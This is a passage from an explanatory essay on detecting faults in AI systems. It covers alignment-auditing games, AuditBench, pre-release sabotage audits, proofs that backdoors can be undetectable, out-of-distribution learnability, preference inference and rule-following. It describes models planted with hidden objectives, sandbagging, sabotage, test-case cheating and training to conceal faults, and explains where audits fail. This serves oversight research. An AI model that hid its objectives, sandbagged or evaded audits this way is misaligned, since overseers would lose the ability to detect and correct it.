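| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place |
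| population | 7.7% | They like to see a country's population in brackets |
| for | 7.7% | None |

"Population" was on the list of words no more often than "for", and Kocher and colleagues could connect it to a belief because they had a list of all 52 beliefs. An auditor without the list of beliefs might still see "chocolate" and think of asking for a few recipes. The choice of text also affects which words appear. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to express probabilities.

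Diff Mining also finds changes that nobody would call a fault. In a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. When the training data also included ordinary web text, the new model often gave higher scores to pornographic words. The method takes little compute and is useful as a first step, but it requires an earlier version of the model that splits text into the same tokens. It also requires the models' token scores, which an outsider who can only chat with the model does not see.

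### The auditing game

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which four teams of people examined the original version of the model that believed in the 52 quirks. The teams had to find the objective behind many seemingly unrelated oddities. For instance, when asked to explain photosynthesis, the open copy of the model gave a percentage and repeated it as odds, recommended two documentaries, and urged the user to keep up with scientific progress. Each habit looks harmless, but they all come from an aim to please reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

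Some of the techniques in the original study required only prompts. The model had been trained to conceal its biases when replying as an assistant, so auditors could ask it to write the user's next message instead. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. Auditors also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, although this autoencoder had been trained on the documents that taught the model its false beliefs.

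Techniques that work on one model may not work on a close copy. After Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist a wide range of attempts to make it confess, both prompting techniques revealed almost nothing.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play the same game repeatedly, unlike people, who know the answer after the first time. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Four independent attempts at the 13% rate would have a 43% chance of producing at least one success, but somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The agent's most important tools were for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Anthropic had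 used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

Marks and colleagues' game had only a faulty model, so it could not show how often auditors accuse a good one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with both good models and models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. The sandbagging models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a password, which proved that they still had the ability. The team that prepared the models could also include good ones designed to look suspicious. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditors had to classify two sandbagging models and three good ones, and got only one of the five right.

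### AuditBench

Results from one or two models are weak evidence of which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, one subtly favours Russia's interests, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers taught each behaviour with either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents that described the model as behaving that way. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them further in one of two ways. One used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised answers that did. The second method made the behaviour harder to detect.

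An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model, so each result below is based on 896 attempts.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% |
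| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the first words of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the results. Without this helper, having the model continue raw text did not help, largely because the agent never tried the technique in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Honesty steering made things worse because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

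Five of the tools in the study read or changed the model's activations. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained with penalties for confessing. Examining the internals seemed more helpful in the auditing game, but the agent in that game could also search the training data, and the model had one objective behind dozens of habits.

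An agent can get the right evidence from a tool and still reach the wrong answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

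None of the tools compared the planted model with the original Llama, so the agent had to rely on its own idea of how an assistant normally behaves. That was often not enough for the harder models. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Repeating the experiment with Diff Mining would be worthwhile, because it can compare the planted model's scores with the original's.

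### Audits before release

Anthropic audits its own models before it releases them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found behaviours that the company described in its 2025 report on Claude 4. One was a "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency for some long conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. Nobody had to specify this behaviour in advance for the agent to find it. The anomaly may not be a deviation, though, since it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with it.

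Jiralerspong and Bricken recount that Anthropic, also in 2025, used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested emerged during training. Anthropic compared the model with an earlier stage of the same training, which can show when a change began as well as what it was.

A company that finds nothing in an audit needs to know whether its methods would have found a serious fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's methods on five models. Three had been trained to sabotage the company, though not to hide it, and two were harmless. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect open sabotage by current Claude models. But with only two harmless models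 in the test, even an auditor who wrongly flags one harmless model in four would clear both more than half the time. The result is also weak evidence that the audit would catch a saboteur that conceals what it is doing, which is the harder problem in both the auditing game and AuditBench.

### Reading a system's target from its internals

An overseer might instead try to read a system's goals directly from its internals. A thermostat needs a stored target temperature to switch between heating and cooling a room. Similarly, an AI agent that chooses among plans needs some way of ranking their outcomes. The agent uses this information before it acts, so an overseer who could read it might step in before any harm was done. This approach would not need an earlier version of the model and could reveal a fault that every version shared.

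In a neural network, the target will probably be extremely hard to find, and it may not be stored in one place. The closest result so far comes from the open copy of the auditing game's model. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that became active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added a needless decimal place, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. The feature was also active on the documents that had taught the model its false beliefs, which suggests that the model connected these habits internally.

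They found the feature, however, by reading the 20 most active features while knowing what the model was trained to do. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor would not have learned much from its usual meaning. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), is similarly cautious about whether current methods of studying a model's internals are good enough to detect the failures that behavioural tests miss.

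Even with a perfect reading of a model's aims, the overseer would still have to judge whether those aims suit the setting. Suppose the overseer finds that the invoice agent aims to pay every supplier by the due date. That would explain why it accepts surcharges and splits large payments, but the company would still have to decide whether paying on time matters more than having a manager approve large payments.

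### Planted faults and real ones

Nearly all the success rates for audits come from models with planted faults, because researchers can't otherwise tell whether an auditor is right. Such faults may be unusually easy to find, since fine-tuning on one narrow subject alters a small part of a model's internals in an easily readable way. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data, a method based on activations became less effective, though Diff Mining still outperformed it at every mixture they tried. Real developers train on many subjects at once, so a real fault might be harder to detect than in either test.

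In AuditBench, models that had learned planted behaviours from documents were much easier to catch than models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind more closely resembles a future model with a fault that nobody planted, and they recommend testing detection tools on both.

Planted faults may also be harder to find in one respect, because many of these models were trained to conceal them, while GPT-4o's flattery was visible in ordinary conversation. But a company looking for an ordinary fault has to distinguish it from all the changes the company intended. The list of changes in a new version of the invoice agent might include shorter emails, more tables, faster replies and split payments, and the first three could be what the company wanted from the fine-tuning.

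### What auditors find suspicious

In the auditing game and AuditBench, an auditor succeeds by naming the fault that somebody planted. Reporting a genuine flaw that Llama already had counts as a wrong guess. A real audit has no known answer to check against, so the auditors have to decide what is worth reporting.

What an agent considers suspicious affects what it finds. Petri's default tests mostly involved dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read its summaries often then looked for signs of self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never did. The agents with summaries identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents that had only chat. But they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 attempts, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents.

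Jiralerspong and Bricken made a similar judgement when they picked out features with concerning descriptions, as did Kempf and colleagues when they gave their raters examples of interesting claims. None of them had to write down in advance what a fault would look like, which is the main advantage of model diffing. But they needed some sense of what matters to choose from such long lists. An accountant reviewing the changes in the invoice agent would probably focus on the split payments because she knows why companies require a second signature, while somebody who didn't know might be more interested in the emails.

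## What mathematics says cannot be detected

Many detectors failed on the quirky models, but a better one might still succeed. Researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, no detector can succeed. Those assumptions matter as much as the conclusions, because a detector may still work where one of them is false.

### Learning from normal cases alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, consider a detector that learns only from cases produced by one source and must later recognise cases from any other. An "abnormal" case here is simply one from another source. If π is the share of abnormal cases that the detector will meet, its average error, or *risk*, is

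R = (1 − π) · R_in + π · R_out

where R_in is the share of normal cases it flags and R_out is the share of abnormal cases it misses. Detection is *learnable* if one training method, given enough normal cases, gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest achievable risk. It has to do so for every pair of sources under consideration and every value of π.

The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose normal payments range evenly from $0 to $10,000 and abnormal ones from $8,000 to $12,000. The band from $8,000 to $10,000 contains 20% of the normal payments and half of the abnormal ones. Flagging the band reduces the total error only if π, the share of all payments that are abnormal, is above 2/7, or about 29%. But the training data look the same whatever π is, so collecting more normal payments can't settle whether to flag the band. Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap makes detection unlearnable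 for standard neural-network detectors with a single normal class. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if π is known in advance. The detector then makes as few errors as the overlap allows, which may still be many.

Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and abnormal inputs never overlap. Suppose the invoice agent has paid bills of $100 and $102, and a bill for $101 arrives. The record can't show whether the normal source sometimes produces that amount or only the abnormal source does. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detection is unlearnable for detectors of limited flexibility if they can treat infinitely many inputs as normal. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it remains unlearnable even when any detection rule is allowed, which disproves a conjecture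 by Fang and colleagues.

If there are finitely many possible inputs, a detector can memorise the normal ones and flag everything else. Invoices of limited length meet this condition, but the overseer might have to wait until the agent had received nearly every possible invoice.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

A detector can do much better when every abnormal case differs from every normal one by at least a known amount. Suppose every abnormal payment differs from every normal one by more than $100, and all normal payments lie within a range of $10,000. The detector can divide the range into 100 bands of $100 and accept any payment in a band where it has already seen a normal one. It never accepts an abnormal payment, and after 1,000 normal examples it wrongly flags at most about 3.7% of new normal payments on average. The guarantee weakens quickly as the detector uses more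 measurements. With ten instead of one, it would have to divide the possible payments into at least 100¹⁰ regions.

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions are sufficient:

| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable? | Can anyone say in advance how many examples are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
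| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They don't overlap, and the normal region is convex, so it contains everything between any two normal cases | Not with two or more measurements | No |
| The same, and the normal cases have a density | Yes | No |

Detectors often work well on standard tests, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the test data may have convenient properties of this kind. In many tests, for example, the normal cases are handwritten digits and the abnormal ones are photographs. A deviation need not differ this much from normal behavior. If someone splits an $18,000 bill in two, each half looks exactly like an honest $9,000 bill when viewed alone. Fang and colleagues say that abnormal cases close to normal ones may overlap with them, and that there is still no theory of when such cases can be detected.

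Examples of false statements, labelled as false, also help. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct statements alone is as hard as identifying a language from examples of its sentences, which is impossible for many collections of languages. If the detector also receives labelled false statements, detection is always possible "in the limit", meaning that the detector eventually stops making mistakes. The definition does not cap the number of examples this takes.

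Without labels, even a detector that keeps learning can't tell a change in normal cases from the arrival of abnormal ones. Suppose 1% of a company's invoices used to exceed $50,000, and now about 6% do. The company may have started buying larger machines, or fraudulent invoices may now make up 5% of the total. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calculates what this ambiguity costs. If α is the share of legitimate invoices that the detector may flag, and π is the share of fraudulent ones, then in the worst case it can guarantee to catch no more than

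κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the frauds. With α at 1% and π at 5%, this is about 17%. If the company is buying machines, the detector may flag only 1% of all invoices, or about one in six of the large ones. It has to treat the large invoices the same way if they are fraudulent, because the amounts are identical. A record of what the company ordered would remove the difficulty, but that is additional information.

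### Why a perfect model of the data is not enough

Many detectors flag cases in regions where past cases are sparse. They measure this by *density*, which is probability per unit of some scale. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the method can fail even if the detector knows the density exactly. Describing a payment differently doesn't change the payment, so it shouldn't change whether the payment is an anomaly. But it does change the density. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), then

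p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density.

Suppose one analyst records payments in thousands of dollars, x, with density e^(−x). Another records the natural logarithm, z = ln x, because equal steps in z represent equal percentage changes in the payment. Since dz/dx = 1/x, the density on her scale is x · e^(−x).

| Payment | Density on the dollar scale | Density on the logarithmic scale |
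|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.905 | 0.090 |
| $1,000 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Neither analyst has made a mistake. On the first scale, a payment within $5 of $1,000 is less likely than one within $5 of $100 (0.4% compared with 0.9%). On the second, a payment within 5% of $1,000 is about four times as likely as one within 5% of $100 (3.7% compared with 0.9%).

If each analyst flags the 5% of payments with the lowest density, the one using dollars flags payments above about $3,000, while the other flags payments below about $42 or above about $4,800. A third analyst could replace each amount with the share of payments that are smaller. The density would then be 1 everywhere, and no payment would stand out.

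Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable change of scale can produce any ranking of the cases by density. When each case has two or more measurements, a change of description can even swap the densities of a normal case and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Requiring the data to follow a bell-shaped distribution therefore doesn't help.

The argument doesn't rule out detectors that compare two densities. If an overseer divides the density of normal payments by the density she expects for abnormal ones, a change of scale affects both equally and the ratio stays the same. This requires her to specify how she expects abnormal payments to be distributed. Using density alone amounts to assuming that abnormal payments are equally likely at every point on the chosen scale.

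The formula also doesn't apply directly to text, which consists of separate tokens with their own probabilities. But somebody still has to decide what counts as the same case. Two letters that give the same advice in different words can be counted as one outcome or two, and that choice affects their probabilities.

Choosing a representation therefore means deciding which differences matter. On a dollar scale, a difference of $5 counts the same everywhere, while on a logarithmic scale a difference of 5% does. A company that requires a signature above $10,000 may care most about payments just below that amount, but neither scale gives them special weight. Zhong and colleagues made a similar choice when they had Hodoscope leave project names out of its summaries.

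### Tampering that no efficient test can find

Other theorems concern what an overseer can compute. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but these almost never trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two limits on what the bank could discover:

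| What the bank can examine | Models covered | What no efficient test can do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Any classifier | Find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the parameters and the training data | Two families of simple networks | Tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one | Certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard |

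A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorems don't rule out making the backdoor useless without finding it. The bank could require proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, including its use of random numbers. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the secret alterations are.

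Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the 2022 results for a fully visible model cover only networks with one hidden layer and don't establish how much more someone can do with the key than without it. Their own theorem covers some deeper networks, for which even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish tampered models from honest ones. For example, if the distributions of tampered and honest models differ by 0.01 in total variation, a test that receives one or the other with equal probability is right at most 50.5% of the time.

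The backdoor in this theorem lets the trainer find very different inputs for which the model gives unusually similar outputs. Honestly trained models also have such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The tampering leaves almost no trace because it mainly changes what the trainer knows. The theorem requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, along with limits on the later layers. Language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

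### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that triggers it. At ARC, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input from the source as the trigger.
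3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had been altered.

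With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. The best defender's chance of error is within a constant factor of dε, until it reaches a half. To achieve this, the defender learns a new function from a random sample of the given function's answers and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

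Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the attacker can change one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of missing every altered one, and the proof implies that the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, so the attacker's changes would have to be far rarer for this guarantee to be useful.

The general method also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it also has an efficient defence. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. One of these tools would scramble a program so that nobody could efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from.

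For *decision trees*, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a defender can succeed by looking at the path the tree took. An exception that affects very few inputs must come at the end of a long series of questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches an endpoint after 20 or more questions, so the defender can flag any input that does. This is a small, working example of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it doesn't extend easily. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor in which every component receives only common patterns of inputs, even on the trigger, unless somebody first rewrites the formula.

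### Faults that nobody built to be undetectable

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and later turns against its overseers. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling their proof uses, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, overseers can examine the whole training process, which may give them an advantage. But a real model's trigger need not be random, so a defence that relies on randomness may not work on real models. A defence that learns a new function could also reproduce the problem if similar learning caused it.

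A model can also pass its tests without using cryptography. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that can pick up signs that they are being tested. If two accounts of a model's aims predict the same behaviour on every test but different behaviour elsewhere, we can't use the test results to choose between them. The paper assumes that such pairs of accounts exist, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It is harder to determine how well a particular model can distinguish a test from real use.

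Faults that enter through training data may be easier to reconstruct than the cryptographic results suggest. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a model its trigger condition only through the labels on training examples. If training teaches the model the condition, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that such a defender could not learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the condition was learnable and stayed at chance when it was not.

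Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger condition, not noticing that a model has one. The defender needs a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, so somebody must already have recognised the bad behaviour in enough cases to label them.

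## Whether a norm can be broken before anyone has defined it

An overseer who labels an act as bad must have some idea of what the system should have done instead. If nobody has written that down, the overseer can look for it in how people behave, but behavior alone is not enough to work out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is true even if the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The company with the invoice agent could study the payments its bookkeepers made before the agent arrived, but it would need more than those records to work out what it wants.

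### Dividing behaviour into aims and mistakes

A *policy*, π, gives a person's action in each situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation from −1 to 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. This is true because p can be a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

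Suppose a bookkeeper pays every bill of up to $100 and refuses every larger one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations that fit any policy whatever. For a bill of $40 and a bill of $400, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for paying $40 | Reward for refusing $40 | Reward for paying $400 | Reward for refusing $400 | Was refusing the $400 bill a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
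| Indifferent (follows the policy whatever the rewards) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing was at stake |
| Greedy (takes the action with the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Anti-greedy (takes the action with the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Yes |

With the greedy planner, the bookkeeper wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, while with the anti-greedy one she wants the opposite and gets every bill wrong. Nobody would believe any of the three explanations. It is more sensible to think that she wants to pay every genuine bill but greatly overestimates how many large ones are fraudulent, in which case refusing a genuine $400 bill is a mistake. Or she may want to keep cash in the bank during a bad month and pay only bills too small to be worth disputing, in which case she meant to refuse the $400 bill. Her behaviour fits all five explanations equally well.

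Anyone who calls an act an error has therefore already divided the behaviour into an aim and a failure to achieve it. If the bookkeepers paid a fuel surcharge for ten years, the payments look the same whether the company was content to pay it or nobody noticed it. Another ten years of records wouldn't settle the question, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

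A wrong guess about the bookkeeper's reward function could lead to a much worse result. An assistant's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best result available under the bookkeeper's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the bookkeeper's behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret.

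### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function gives the policy and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate explanations consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

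Simplicity can't even distinguish an explanation from its reverse. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose we explain the bookkeeper's payments by saying that she wants to treat suppliers fairly and mostly succeeds. The reversed explanation is that she wants to cheat them but is so bad at it that she mostly treats them fairly. Both explanations predict the same payments, and a program that encodes the reversed one is longer by little more than two minus signs.

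Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect the sensible explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones, though they don't prove it. A full account of somebody's irrationality has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear the argument for the other side. Their formal result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would already have to know which explanation was the sensible one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the sensible explanation either.

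Ruling out the bad explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people probably want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. They don't conclude that nobody can learn what other people want. People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

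### From people to AI systems

The theorem concerns inferring human preferences from human behaviour, so it applies fairly directly to an overseer trying to infer the company's standard from its bookkeepers' records. Armstrong and Mindermann don't extend it to an AI system's own aims. That extension seems reasonable as far as the mathematics goes, since the proof doesn't require a person to carry out the policy.

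The overseer of an AI system can often examine its internals as well as its behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how that might help. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win money, and think from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she calls when her chance of winning is above or below a half. But this works only if we have correctly identified the quantity that represents her chance of winning, and working out what internal quantities represent is a large part of the difficulty of reading a neural network.

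An overseer can sometimes judge an action without knowing the system's aims. If she knows that an invoice was forged, she can call the payment wrong without deciding whether the agent was fooled or dishonest. She still needs to know what the company wants, which is where the theorem applies most directly and matters most to her.

### Plus and quus

In a book published in 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke found a more radical puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose a clerk has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

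x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the clerk has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and states of mind, and asks which of them makes 125 the right way to continue. He isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic. If she remembers an instruction, such as to count two heaps together, he can ask what she meant by "count". Pointing out that addition is the simpler function doesn't satisfy him either.

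Quus is an absurd function, as Kripke readily admits, but ordinary data can raise the same difficulty. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, ask what comes next in the series 2, 4, 8. The answer is 16 if each number is twice the one before. It is 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 by turns, and 7,004 if the nth number is

1,165n³ − 6,989n² + 12,814n − 6,988

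A detector that flags 10 as an anomaly relies on the assumption that each number is double the last. Similarly, suppose the invoice agent has paid every bill so far, and none was above $50,000. Its record fits both "pay valid bills" and "pay valid bills up to $50,000 and ask a person about the rest". When a bill for $60,000 arrives, the record doesn't determine whether paying it continues the agent's past practice or breaks with it.

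### Correction by a community

Kripke, replying on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact about the clerk alone. Her colleagues say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we judge that somebody means green by "green" because she uses the word as we do. This practice is useful because it lets people rely on one another, as a shopper who wants five apples relies on the grocer to count the way she does.

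A clerk can make a mistake in addition even if her colleagues have never written down a definition of addition, because they would still correct her. A norm could therefore exist in the way people correct each other long before anybody stated it. This gives an overseer most of what she needs to detect when an AI system deviates from an unwritten standard.

But this view leaves little room for a mistake that everybody makes. If the whole trade pays illicit surcharges and nobody objects, the payments may not violate any practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a deeper objection, which philosophers have pressed since the 1980s. "Say that somebody means addition only if she agrees with the rest of us" is itself a rule, so if no facts determine what accords with a rule, no facts determine what accords with this one.

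Correction also has to continue. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a language model in a test is held only to a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. A detector fitted once to old invoices also relies on a fixed record, but the bookkeepers who settled those invoices might judge a new kind of bill differently tomorrow.

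### Would and should

Other philosophers look for the missing fact in the clerk's dispositions, meaning how she would answer sums nobody has set her. On this view, she means addition if she would answer 125. One problem is that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person who could add such numbers would need a brain the size of the universe.

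The problem of error matters more for detection. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a strange function for which 28 is correct, and he can never be wrong as long as he answers as he is disposed to. A defender of the dispositional view can exclude the answers Smith gives when something goes wrong, but must then explain what counts as going wrong without mentioning the right answers, which is hard.

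Smith is in the same position as the bookkeeper whose greedy planner has exactly the same goals as she does. An overseer who used all of the invoice agent's dispositions as the standard for judging it would never find a deviation, however thoroughly she had tested the agent. Trusted data avoid this problem because somebody has already used a standard from outside the record to remove the agent's mistakes.

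### Testing models for rules

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's puzzle into tests of ten language models. They argue that a finite set of right answers, even to unfamiliar questions, doesn't show that a model has learned the rule behind them. They therefore tested separately whether a model could state a rule and whether it could apply it.

In one test, a model read a school maths problem about a woman who has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It had to write a general formula for the problem, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply that formula to a matching problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. The test used 214 such pairs of problems.

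| Model | Solved the second problem directly | Solved it with its own formula | The same, with an extended range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

An overseer who saw only the direct answers would have thought the two models almost equally good. Models also sometimes stated a rule correctly but failed to apply it. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems and applied 181 of them correctly to ordinary numbers, but only 90 to the extended range.

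In another test, Barman and colleagues gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with a correct record of the steps. Its accuracy fell to 39% on 35-digit sums. The model may have added correctly in some other way and written the steps carelessly. Even so, the right answers were poor evidence that it had followed the rule.

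These are open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But even a perfect score would not answer Kripke's sceptic, because a model that adds correctly up to 35 digits could still depart from addition at 36. A poor score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned a different rule, or it may have learned addition and, like Smith, make mistakes. Barman and colleagues expect a model that follows a rule to get gradually worse as problems grow, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that it has learned something narrower. That is a sensible way to distinguish the two, but it relies on an assumption about what mistakes look like. They could score the answers only because they had chosen tasks whose rule everybody already knows.

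### Knowing cases before criteria

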